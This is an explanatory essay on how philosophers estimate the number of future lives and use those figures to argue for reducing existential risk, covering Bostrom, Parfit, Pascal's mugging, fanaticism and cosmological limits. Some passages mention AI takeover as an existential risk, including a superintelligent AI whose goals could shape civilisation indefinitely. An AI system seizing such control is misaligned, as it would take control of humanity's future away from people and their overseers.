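# Astronomical numbers of future lives in the case for reducing existential risk

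## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Some philosophers argue that lowering the risk of human extinction, even by a minute amount, does more good than almost anything else a person or a government could do. Their reason is the number of people who may live in the future. If humanity survives, those people could vastly outnumber everyone alive today, and an action that makes survival slightly more likely gets credit for a slice of all their lives. In one line:

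value of an action ≈ Δp × N × v

Here Δp is the absolute amount by which the action lowers the probability of catastrophe, N is the number of people who would live in the future if no catastrophe occurred, and v is the value of one life.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) took N, the number of future lives, to be 10^16, which is roughly a billion people at a time for a billion years. Other estimates exceed 10^50. He then imagined an action that cuts existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in a hundred million. Multiplying the two gives an expected benefit of 100 million lives, a hundred times that of saving a million people.

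The 100 million is an expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one in ten chance of rescuing fifty people has an expected value of five lives, so on this measure it beats the certain rescue of four. The formula follows from this definition. If the probability of extinction is p, survival brings N further lives and extinction brings none, then the expected number of future lives is (1 − p) × N. An action that lowers the probability of extinction by Δp raises that number to (1 − p + Δp) × N, a gain of Δp × N. The gain is the same whether the initial risk was one in ten or one in ten thousand, although Δp cannot be larger than p.

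### Existential risk and Parfit's three outcomes

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A comet that killed everyone would be an example of the first, and a world regime that permanently blocked technological progress would be an example of the second, even if nobody died in setting it up. Bostrom also includes a rich and capable future in which machines without consciousness have replaced people, since arguably nobody would be there to enjoy it. By "humanity" he means intelligent life that originated on Earth, so descendants of a different species could still count as survivors.

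A disaster from which civilisation recovers does not count as existential, however many people it kills. Bostrom points out that the two world wars and the Spanish flu barely show on a graph of world population over the last century.

The idea that total destruction is uniquely bad is older than the term "existential risk". In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99% war. If only deaths matter, they are right, because the first difference involves 99 times as many deaths as the second.

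Parfit thought the second difference "very much greater". He wrote that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the whole of that possible history were a day, everything up to now would have taken a fraction of a second. The survivors of the 99% war could eventually continue that history (Parfit assumes they would recover), whereas the 100% war would end it.

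Parfit expected two groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would regret the loss of all the happiness that could have existed. Others think the mere sum of happiness has little value and care about science, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would agree because the greatest achievements in these areas probably lie in future centuries. Only the utilitarian reason can be written as Δp × N, since people in the second group can accept Parfit's verdict on the war without counting future lives.

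### What the multiplication needs

Bostrom explicitly states the assumptions behind his multiplication. He assumes that value adds up across people, so 10^16 similar lives are worth 10^16 times as much as one. Someone who thinks each extra life matters less as the total grows would get a smaller product, perhaps a far smaller one. The lives also have to be good on the whole, or v would be zero or negative.

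The argument also requires that a life count the same whenever it takes place. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley make this an explicit premise in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. If a planner instead discounts welfare by 1% a year merely because it lies in the future, a steady population of a billion people lasting a billion years counts for about as much as a hundred years of that population with no discount. N falls from 10^16 lives to about 10^9. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) call a zero discount rate of this kind "near-essential" to their reasoning. They report an almost universal consensus for it among moral philosophers, but economists are more divided. In a survey of discounting specialists that the paper cites, 38% agreed.

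The remaining assumption, which is the most disputed, concerns people who do not exist yet. Suppose a couple could have a happy child without making anyone else better or worse off. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, so having the child makes the world better. The online textbook chapter *Population Ethics* stresses that this is good in itself, apart from any joy the child brings to others.

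On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effect on people who exist, or who will exist whatever we do. The couple's choice is then neutral, because if they stay childless, nobody has missed out. *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (EJT, 2024) observes that a main supposed benefit of reducing existential risk is then no benefit at all. The deaths of people now alive still matter in full, but N shrinks to about eight billion, and Bostrom's one-in-a-hundred-million reduction in risk is worth about 80 lives instead of 100 million.

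Both views have awkward consequences, for which Parfit's book is the usual source. The total view leads to what he named the Repugnant Conclusion: a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with wonderful ones. Person-affecting views run into trouble because our policies change who will be born. If a country adopts a risky form of nuclear energy, different people will meet and have different children. A disaster centuries later may then kill people who owe their existence to the policy. If their lives were worth living, the policy was worse for none of them, yet it seems bad. Greaves's *Population axiology* reviews a series of proofs that no theory of this subject can satisfy every intuition people have about it, so choosing a theory means choosing which intuition to give up.

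People who accept the assumptions behind the multiplication usually become longtermists. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) define longtermism roughly as the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism is the further claim that far-future effects are the most important feature of our most important decisions. Greaves and MacAskill take the far future to start about a century from now. They picture a philanthropist deciding where to give her money, with global poverty and AI safety among the options. If strong longtermism is true, her choice should depend mostly on the effects her money would have more than about a century from now.

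### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Multiplying tiny chances by huge payoffs can lead to odd conclusions, and the standard illustration is a comic dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009). A mugger stops the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal in a dark alley. He has forgotten his gun, so he offers to bring Pascal ten times the wallet's contents tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal refuses because he puts the chance that the man would keep such a promise at perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger then raises his offer to 2,000 times the contents. Pascal reasonably replies that the wallet holds 10 livres, and a stranger is much less likely to come back with 20,000 livres than with 100.

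So the mugger offers happy days instead of money. He has heard that Pascal maximises expected value and thinks that twice as many happy days are always exactly twice as good. He says he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can grant any number of happy days by magic. Pascal thinks this is absurd but doesn't rule it out. He puts the chance that the man has such powers and will use them as promised at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^-16).

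Pascal values the 10 livres at one happy day, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the trade exactly fair. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which makes the expected gain 10^18 × 10^-16, or 100 happy days. Pascal admits that he sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in which an expected-value maximiser gives up something certain for a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Bostrom credits the name to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used it in a 2007 blog post. The name alludes to Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Bostrom's mugger insists that his powers are finite, so the puzzle does not depend on infinite payoffs. Critics have since likened the case for reducing existential risk to the mugger's offer.

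Fanaticism is the general principle behind Pascal's surrender: any certain good can be outweighed by a large enough good, however small its probability. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, puts it formally. For any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that a gamble with probability ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. (Here v stands for any sure good, and need not be one life.)

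Anyone who combines expected value with the total view has to accept this. The gamble is better whenever V is greater than v divided by ε, and on the total view a big enough V always exists, because adding more happy lives raises the total without limit. If the sure thing saves a billion lives and the gamble has one chance in 10^100 of succeeding, the gamble is better for any prize above 10^109 lives. In Wilkinson's example, a donor has $2,000, which will certainly prevent one death from malaria if spent on bednets. The donor could instead fund research on running minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future, with a minuscule chance of making endless blissful lives possible. Wilkinson finds the fanatical answer counterintuitive but defends it, arguing that every way of avoiding it is worse.

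### The chance of a catastrophe and the chance of preventing it

AI became the main application of the argument because experts rated the danger high while few people were working on it. Greaves and MacAskill put the usual expert estimate of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at 1–10%, compared with a 1 in 150 million chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across will hit the Earth in the next hundred years. They add that an AI takeover might leave an enormous population living under bad rule, so preventing one could matter even to people who see no value in creating extra lives.

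High estimates of the danger have also encouraged a confusion between p, the probability that the catastrophe happens, and Δp, the probability that one's own action prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. p drops out of the formula, leaving Δp. The forum post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports asking people who work on AI safety how likely human extinction is in the next decade, and getting answers such as 10%, 20% and 50%, but never "1 in 1 sextillion". It concludes that worrying about AI is ordinary prudence and not Pascalian, but those percentages are estimates of p.

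In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) uses a story to separate the probability of an AI catastrophe ("p(doom)" in slang) from the probability that a given action would prevent it. At the end of time, God will flip a coin to send everyone to heaven (heads) or hell (tails). A stranger in an alley claims that he can make the coin land heads, and offers to do so in exchange for a wallet. The probability that he is telling the truth is one in a "bajillion", but the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. The stranger protests that this can't be a Pascal's mugging because the probability of hell is 50%, which is true but no reason to give him the wallet.

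Greaves and MacAskill give more realistic numbers, intended to be cautious. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century, and suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would reduce that risk by a hundredth. So p is one in 1,000, and Δp for the full $1 billion is one in 100,000. For a $10,000 donation with a proportional effect, Δp is one in ten billion.

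So the size of Δp depends on who is choosing. In the comments on Thornley's post, one reader defended the reply that AI safety can't be a mugging because p(doom) is high. The reader said that people usually give this reply when discussing what society or a government should do, and that they assume a government could greatly reduce the risk. Thornley accepted this, but thought the same assumption about an individual was far too doubtful to leave unstated when the question is whether that person should enter the field. Another reader noted that people who try to avert an AI catastrophe may also help to cause one, and Thornley agreed that the calculation should include this chance. Δp is therefore a net figure, and it could be negative for some well-meant actions.

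## How future lives are counted

Every estimate of N multiplies the time that humanity will last by the number of people who can live at once. If a lifetime is about a century, the sum is

N ≈ number of centuries × lives per century

The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated the number of future lives in a 1983 *Foreign Affairs* article about nuclear war. He assumed a constant population, lifetimes of about 100 years and another ten million years of humanity, which he took to be typical for a successful species. Ten million years is 100,000 lifetimes, so a population of five billion gives 500 trillion future people (5 × 10^14). Bostrom's figure of 10^16 comes from a similar calculation.

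If humanity stays on Earth, its duration is harder to estimate than its population. Greaves and MacAskill list several benchmarks for duration. Our species has survived for over 200,000 years, which suggests that it would last at least 87,000 more if natural hazards were the only threat. The average mammal species lasts between half a million and six million years. Mass extinctions happen every 30 to 100 million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion. The highest of these figures is more than 10,000 times the lowest. Population estimates vary less. The UN expects about 11 billion people in 2100, and most estimates of how many people the Earth can sustain exceed 5 billion. Greaves and MacAskill think that future technology could plausibly raise the sustainable population to a trillion.

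Estimates are much larger when they cover a wider region (the Solar System, the Milky Way or every galaxy within reach) and include digital minds. These would be conscious minds running on computers, such as detailed emulations of human brains. The energy of one star could support many more digital minds than biological people.

### Lives lost per century of delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, asked how many lives we lose by putting off the settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxy groups to which the Milky Way belongs. His calculation has three inputs:

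10^13 stars × 10^42 operations per second per star ÷ 10^17 operations per second per brain = 10^38 minds at a time

The star count is a rough approximation. The 10^42 figure comes from a speculative design by the futurist Robert Bradbury for a planet-sized computer that runs on a star's energy. The 10^17 figure is at the high end of typical estimates of the human brain's processing power. Bostrom thinks that simulating the minds' surroundings in enough detail would take little additional computing power.

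If each mind lives for a century, 10^38 minds at a time means 10^38 lives per century. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so each second of delay means about 3 × 10^28 fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29.

For readers who doubt that computers could house people, he repeats the calculation with biological humans. He supposes that an average star could sustain 10^10 of them, so the supercluster could hold 10^23. Each second of delay then loses more than ten trillion (10^13) lives. Assuming computers rather than biological bodies multiplies the estimate by 10^15.

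Bostrom was responding to a larger estimate by Ćirković, who calculated in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* that each century of delay loses about 5 × 10^46 lives. Ćirković started with the energy that the supercluster's stars radiate in a century and assumed that a future civilisation could use a tenth of it for computing. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for processing one bit of information at a given temperature, and he used the current temperature of space, 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. This gave about 5 × 10^69 bits. He then divided by 10^23 bits per human being, a figure from the physicist Freeman Dyson, to get the number of lives.

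Ćirković called his estimate conservative, partly because it left out other sources of energy. Bostrom disagreed, because he wanted a lower bound and no known technology comes close to using the stars' output as efficiently as the estimate assumes. Bostrom's own figure relies only on machines that someone had at least outlined in print.

The two results differ by a factor of about 500 million because of their inputs, although both were meant to be cautious and cover the same group of galaxies. Ćirković assumes computers that get over a million times as much work out of each star as Bostrom's do. He also assumes that a life takes only 10^23 bits, whereas Bostrom's 10^17 operations per second for a century comes to about 3 × 10^26. But Ćirković's supercluster has only a tenth as much starlight.

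### From a rate to a total

The figures so far are rates of loss, and a total also requires a duration. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom supplied a duration and extended the region to everything humanity could ever reach, whose edge he put at 4.74 billion parsecs, or about 15.5 billion light-years. A sphere of that radius contains ordinary matter equal to roughly 3 × 10^21 suns. Bostrom assumed one sun's worth of starlight for every hundred suns' worth of matter, which gives about 3 × 10^19 stars.

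For the biological estimate, he supposed that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. With 3 × 10^16 such planets, each providing 10^18 years of human life, the total is 3 × 10^34 life-years, which he reports as 10^34. He grants that the inputs about starlight and habitable planets are debatable, but says that errors of a few orders of magnitude would hardly matter with a total this large.

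For the digital estimate, he kept the 2003 assumptions about computers and brains. The 3 × 10^19 stars could run 3 × 10^44 minds at a time. If stars last five billion years on average, that gives 1.5 × 10^54 years of experience, or 1.5 × 10^52 lives of a hundred years each, which he rounded to 10^54 life-years and 10^52 lives. The result is consistent with the earlier estimate of 10^38 lives per century, multiplied by three million for the additional stars and by 50 million centuries.

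Bostrom also writes that 10^54 life-years would take 10^71 computational operations. The second figure is a slip, because it results from multiplying operations per second by years without converting the years to seconds. The correct figure is about 5 × 10^78. The error doesn't affect the number of life-years.

A year later, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) raised the digital total a millionfold, to at least 10^58 lives. According to the forum post *Superintelligence 8*, which summarizes the chapter, this figure is derived from a total of 10^85 operations, so a hundred-year life takes about 10^27 operations.

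Most of the increase comes from assuming better computers. Bostrom now imagined surrounding each star with solar collectors (a "Dyson sphere") that power circuits close to the thermodynamic limit. Each star would yield about 10^47 operations per second, 100,000 times as many as before. He also assumed probes that travel at up to 99% of the speed of light and reach about 10^20 stars. The biological figure also rose to about 10^35 lives, mainly because he now guessed that one star in ten could have a habitable planet, up from one in a thousand.

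Lives and life-years are easy to confuse in these estimates. Within a few sentences, Bostrom's 2013 paper gives the Earthbound figure in lives (10^16) and the next two in life-years (10^34 and 10^54). On these figures, settling space makes the biological future about 10^16 times as large, because 10^16 lives of about a century each are 10^18 life-years. Comparing 10^16 directly with 10^34 gives a factor of 10^18 instead. An error of this kind is small next to the gap between Bostrom's and Ćirković's estimates, but it could still overstate the number of lives saved a hundredfold.

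For digital minds, a life-year is a year as the mind experiences it. A computer that runs one mind at ten times human speed does the same amount of computation as one that runs ten minds at normal speed, so speed doesn't change the number of life-years. Converting life-years into lives requires an assumption about how long a digital life lasts, and a mind that never ages might live longer than a hundred years.

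### How much of the universe is within reach

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a signal sent from Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the limit at 16.5 billion light-years and names the region inside it the "affectable universe". He estimates that this region contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. It includes less than 5% of the galaxies we can currently observe.

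Cosmologists call the boundary the event horizon. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places it at a redshift of about 1.8, which matches Ord's distance. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph of a tiny patch of sky, are already beyond it, and we see them by light they emitted long ago.

Ord's star count is at least thirty times the one Bostrom used in 2013, so Bostrom was cautious on this point. But Ord's count covers the largest region that anyone could affect at the speed of light. Spacecraft that average a tenth of that speed would cover a tenth of the distance and reach only a thousandth of the matter, because volume varies with the cube of distance.

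Even at light speed, reaching half of the affectable galaxies would take about 30 billion years, and reaching 90% would take 60 billion. In his 2013 total, Bostrom counts five billion years for every star and ignores travel time, so many of the stars he includes would burn out before anyone arrived. He also leaves out new stars, which errs in the other direction, since Ord expects stars to keep forming for at least a trillion years.

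Bostrom began with the losses caused by delay. Ord calculates that the affectable universe loses about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion. Waiting a million years would forfeit about 0.02% of it, and waiting a billion years about 20%. After some 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain. The wasted starlight that Bostrom described may matter even less, because stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7%. If a future civilisation could use that or a similar energy source, the light lost before it arrived would be insignificant.

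The highest totals assume that a civilisation stores its energy for a trillion years or more before using it for computing. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is still cooling, so the same energy could in principle do vastly more computing later. Bostrom cites a calculation along these lines that gives up to 10^121 operations, or 10^94 lives at 10^27 operations per life. Ord treats such figures only as upper bounds, since it may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably at such low temperatures.

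All these limits depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord says this model is well supported but not settled, and that the limits would need to be recalculated if the acceleration did not continue.

The totals also assume that no other civilisation has claimed the galaxies first. Bostrom confined his 2003 estimate to one supercluster partly because the larger the region, the less sure we can be that it will still be empty when we get there. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilisation*, modelled how expanding civilisations would block one another, and found that if we ever detect one, it will almost certainly limit our own expansion to some extent. Under an online reprint of the *Superintelligence* passage, one reader raised the economist Robin Hanson's theory that fast-expanding aliens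 may be common, which would leave us a much smaller share. Another comment suggests dividing the total "by 1000 or something", which would still leave 10^55 lives.

### Six scenarios and their average

The estimates so far say how many people there could be if things go a certain way. For an expected number of future lives, each scenario also needs a probability. Greaves and MacAskill take six scenarios from a report by the researcher Toby Newberry, who estimated a duration and a carrying capacity for each:

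| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, biological | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, digital | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System, biological | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, digital | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way, biological | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, digital | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

In the first row, humanity lasts a million years, an estimate based on other mammal species. In the Milky Way rows, it lasts ten trillion years, roughly until stars stop forming. The row for biological life in the Solar System has a billion times as many people as the Earth row, which makes sense if they use all of the Sun's output. Greaves and MacAskill note that this output is over two billion times the sunlight power now available to us.

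The figure for the biological Milky Way is harder to reach with ordinary planets. Greaves and MacAskill say that the galaxy has well over 250 million rocky planets in the habitable zones of their stars. At a billion people each, 250 million planets would hold 2.5 × 10^17 people, and the row's figure is 40 million times as large. Reaching it would take either far more crowded planets or a great deal of artificial living space. *Superintelligence* mentions one such design, the O'Neill cylinder, which is a rotating space habitat with residents living on the inside.

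Suppose someone is 90% confident that humanity will stay on Earth in biological form. She gives 9.99% to the biological Solar System and the remaining 0.01% to the biological Milky Way. Multiplying each total by its probability gives three figures to add up:

- Earth: 0.9 × 10^14 = 9 × 10^13 lives
- Solar System: 0.0999 × 10^27 ≈ 10^26 lives
- Milky Way: 0.0001 × 10^36 = 10^32 lives

Her expected number of future lives is 10^32, and leaving out the first two scenarios would change it by about one part in a million. Yet she is 90% confident that the real number will be 10^14. If she then gives the digital Milky Way a one-in-a-billion chance, it adds 10^36 lives to the expected number, which is 10,000 times the original total.

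The largest scenarios mostly determine the expected number of future lives because the scenarios differ in size by many orders of magnitude, while most people's probabilities for them differ by much less. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. By contrast, Greaves and MacAskill show that if we start from 10 billion lives per century for a million years, allowing a 1% chance of a trillion per century for 100 million years raises the expected number a hundredfold.

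They use the same 0.01% for the biological Milky Way and get the same 10^32. The figure depends on the very dense settlement in the table, but much sparser settlement still gives a large number. With only a billion people on each of 250 million planets, there would be 2.5 × 10^28 lives over ten trillion years, and a 0.01% chance of that gives an expected 2.5 × 10^24 lives.

Newberry's own expected total is lower, at about 10^30 lives, compared with the roughly 100 billion people who have lived so far. He gives this figure in the abstract of his report, which appears in the *Supplementary Materials* to MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future*, and describes it as the more speculative of two results. The less speculative result is that humanity can expect at least 100 trillion (10^14) lives if it remains on Earth.

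The six scenarios in the table average as few as 10^30 lives only if the biological Milky Way has a probability of at most one in a million and the digital Milky Way at most one in 10^15. Greaves and MacAskill's 0.01% is a hundred times the first limit. Someone who thinks one in 10^15 is absurdly overconfident should expect far more than 10^30 lives, but how many more depends on a probability for which there is hardly any evidence.

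Greaves and MacAskill choose figures that they consider safely low. Their main estimate is 10^24 expected lives, and they believe any reasonable estimate must be at least that large. They share the worry that such a number could rest entirely on tiny probabilities of speculative futures, so they also use estimates of 10^18 and 10^14. A one-in-a-billion chance that biological humans settle the Solar System is enough to give 10^18. The 10^14 estimate gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds.

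### Consciousness, settlement and lives worth living

The count of future lives depends more on whether computers can be conscious than on any astronomical measurement. In the table, digital minds multiply the population of the Milky Way by a billion. If computers can't be conscious, the rows for digital minds contain no lives, however many operations the machines perform. Greaves and MacAskill argue that leading theories in the philosophy of mind allow for digital consciousness, and that it could well become a reality given the progress of computing.

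Even if digital minds are conscious, they may be hard to count. A reader of the online *Superintelligence* reprint objected that Bostrom's sums assume small, separate, short-lived individuals much like us. Digital beings might be copyable and practically immortal, or live in swarms where the individual isn't what matters. The reader accepted that the future could be huge but thought putting numbers on it was premature.

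Space settlement raises the estimates in the table by at least nine orders of magnitude, even if we compare a digital Earth with a biological Solar System. Greaves and MacAskill know of no scientific obstacle to it, and they think it would be overconfident to be certain or nearly certain that it won't happen. Ord is more guarded about journeys between groups of galaxies. A craft would have to survive for millions of years, then slow down and found a settlement, which he thinks would be particularly hard for flesh-and-blood humans. So doubts about digital minds should also lower our confidence in the largest biological scenarios.

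People might also choose not to fill the available space. Most of the estimates are of carrying capacity, which doesn't account for that choice or for the risk that humanity dies out along the way. Ćirković says that his method gives a maximum. The actual number would depend on social factors that he leaves aside, and he allows that it might fall drastically if, for instance, individuals merged into some kind of collective consciousness. Bostrom calls his totals lower bounds because better technology could support more people, but the number who actually live could still be smaller.

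Finally, the lives have to be worth living. Bostrom considers this a modest assumption, because most people think that even present-day lives are typically worthwhile, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. He may well be right, but a civilisation that could provide such conditions might not do so.

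## How tiny risk reductions were made to outweigh present goods

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argues that utilitarians should care far more about safety than about the speed of technological progress. He estimates that each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster loses 10^29 lives, and he grants that this seems to favor putting everything into speeding up technology, and that few other charitable causes could do as much good. But a delay loses only a small fraction of the future, whereas an existential catastrophe loses all or nearly all of it.

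Galaxies last for billions of years, while our choices could plausibly speed up or slow down space settlement by years or decades. Nick Bostrom therefore concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth delaying settlement by over 10 million years.

He doesn't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a settled supercluster would support r lives a year for T years. A delay of d years loses d × r lives, and lowering the probability of catastrophe by Δp gains Δp × r × T. The two are equal when

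d = Δp × T

If T is a billion years and Δp is 1%, the acceptable delay d is 10 million years. If T is five billion years, the average stellar lifetime that Bostrom assumed in 2013, d is 50 million years. The exact figures are a little higher, because a delay loses value only if humanity survives. Ord's estimate that one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies becomes unreachable each year also gives about 50 million years.

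The number of lives per year, r, cancels out, so someone who thinks computers can never be conscious, and therefore divides Bostrom's population by 10^15, should still accept the same trade-off between safety and speed. The argument depends on a long future and a willingness to count future lives, but not on an astronomical population.

Bostrom then says that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four", and that even the slightest effect on the chance of eventual settlement outweighs any effect on its timing. The claim about timing is slightly exaggerated. If T is a billion years, a one-year delay does as much harm as a one-in-a-billion increase in risk, so waiting a year for a one-in-a-trillion reduction would be a mistake. A ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a hundred million, net of any risk added by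 waiting.

### Present lives on the other side of the scale

The 2003 argument compares future lives with other future lives. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom compared future lives with lives that could be saved today, and the result of that comparison depends heavily on the size of N.

In his Earthbound example, which opened this account, a risk reduction of 10^-8 is worth 10^8 lives, and the multiplication is correct.

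He then makes the point "even more starkly" with digital minds. He starts with 10^52 lives and supposes that this figure has only a 1% chance of being correct. The risk reduction is now "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point", which is 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2, or 10^-20. So the expected benefit is

0.01 × 10^52 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives

But Bostrom writes that it is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives". That is 10^11 × 10^9, or 10^20 lives, which is too low by a factor of ten billion. The error appears in the published *Global Policy* article, not just in a draft. The old British billion (a million million) doesn't explain it either, because the inputs would then give 10^24 lives and the stated result would be 10^26.

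The slip doesn't weaken the argument, since the correct figure favours his conclusion even more. But it shows how hard it is to notice mistakes at this scale. Both 10^20 and 10^30 are so much larger than any good a person could do today that the conclusion looks the same with either figure, so a reader has no practical reason to check.

The choice between the Earthbound and digital figures matters much more. Bostrom says "one might consequently argue" that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than any ordinary good, such as saving a billion lives. But the reduction in his own Earthbound example is worth only 10^8 lives, a tenth of a billion. With 10^16 future lives, the reduction in risk, Δp, must exceed one in ten million to be worth more than saving a billion people. With 10^50 expected lives (a 1% chance of 10^52), it must exceed only one in 10^41. So the claim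 about "the tiniest reduction" depends on giving some credence to an enormous future in space, which in his example consists of digital minds.

He adds that saving a billion people would also change the level of existential risk, and that this side effect, good or bad, would almost certainly matter more than the lives saved. This is easier to believe, even on the Earthbound figure, because saving that many people could well shift the risk by more than one in ten million, although it is hard to say in which direction.

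### The maxipok rule

Bostrom turns these calculations into a rule for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind. The rule, which he calls maxipok, is to "Maximise the probability of an 'OK outcome'", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. People who follow it don't need to estimate N. If the future is valuable enough, they can rank their options solely by how likely each one is to avoid catastrophe.

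Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, the principle of choosing the action with the best worst case. Bostrom points out that the worst case is always extinction, because we can never rule it out completely. For example, a collapse of the vacuum that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could reach us at any moment. Under maximin, we should therefore choose whatever is most enjoyable if the end is coming anyway, and we "ought all to start partying". Under maxipok, we judge actions by how they change the probability of the bad outcome.

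He calls maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, since there are clearly moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. He values it for setting priorities, because altruism is scarce and people shouldn't waste it on projects that merely feel good. He also allows that an existential catastrophe could be beneficial, for example if it prevented a worse one.

The rule is also limited by its definition, which treats every outcome that avoids catastrophe as equally OK. It therefore can't choose between two equally safe policies when one leads to a mediocre future and the other to a wonderful one. It is a reasonable approximation only when differences in safety matter much more than differences among safe futures.

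Neither multiplication in Bostrom's 2013 paper includes a cost, and he doesn't identify an action that would lower existential risk by 10^-8. He suggests that the most cost-effective step may be to fund research into the risks and possible ways of reducing them. Anyone choosing between funding that research and funding a hospital also needs an estimate of how much a given sum would reduce the risk.

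### The price of a small reduction

In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Jason Matheny argued that even very unlikely extinction events may be worth preventing, because the expected benefit includes the value of all future human lives. According to Greaves and colleagues in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, he estimated that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system could halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. Greaves and colleagues multiply this reduction by 10^14 expected future lives to get 50 million lives, at $400 each.

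The Lifeboat Foundation reports that Matheny's own result was about $2.50 per life-year. At that price, $20 billion buys eight billion life-years, which implies a future of about 1.6 × 10^16 life-years, or 1.6 × 10^14 lives of a century each. His estimate of N was therefore close to the one Greaves and colleagues used.

If only the eight billion people alive today are counted, the same system's one-in-two-million reduction in risk saves 4,000 lives in expectation, at $5 million each. Counting future people as well lowers the cost per life by a factor of 12,500.

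Matheny didn't think the case for asteroid defence depended entirely on astronomical numbers of future lives. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes his view that conventional valuations of life would justify spending $16–32 billion a year even if humanity were to die out within a generation. That seems far too much for a one-in-a-million risk per century, so he may have been including smaller impacts that would kill many people without ending the species.

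The same article reports a calculation of this kind used to set a spending limit. The writer Bryan Walsh valued every present and future life at $50,000 and put the cost of extinction at $150 quintillion. On his figures, it would make economic sense to spend up to $750 trillion a year, over nine times the size of the world economy, on preventing a catastrophic asteroid strike. RealClearScience calls this preposterous, and as a budget it is, but the figure is the most that prevention could be worth paying for, which is different from what it would cost. Matheny's calculation is more useful because he starts with the price of a specific project and estimates what that money would buy.

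Nick Beckstead made a more general case in his 2013 doctoral thesis. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) quotes his premises that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, and that if so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great. The possibility of surviving that long is enough for an expected-value calculation. Beckstead concluded that "what matters most" is doing what is best for humanity's long-term trajectory. That trajectory can improve without any change in extinction risk, for instance if later generations live under better institutions.

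### Why the effects might last

Multiplying Δp by all of N assumes that an action taken now still makes a difference in the distant future. Most actions probably don't, or at least not in any way we could predict. Greaves and MacAskill call this the "washing-out hypothesis" and accept that it is true of some decisions.

Greaves and colleagues base their answer on what they call persistent states, conditions that tend to last for an extremely long time once the world enters them. They compare the world to a golf ball that the wind is blowing around a putting green. A nudge makes little lasting difference while the ball is rolling, but if the ball drops into a hole, it stays there. Extinction is one such hole, since humans are very unlikely to evolve again. Survival is another, though a shallower one, because people who escape one threat can still succumb to the next.

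Rule by a superintelligent AI could be a third. It could copy itself indefinitely and wouldn't age, so its goals might shape civilisation for as long as civilisation lasted. If the population remained enormous, the loss would be in v, the value of each life, and not in N. That is why Greaves and MacAskill describe the impact of AI safety work as "as valuable as saving" a number of lives.

### AI safety and bednets

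Greaves and MacAskill then compare how much good $100 can do for the far future and for the near future. Their near-future benchmark is insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They treat this as a rough upper limit on what money can reliably achieve in the near term and leave out any long-run effects of the nets.

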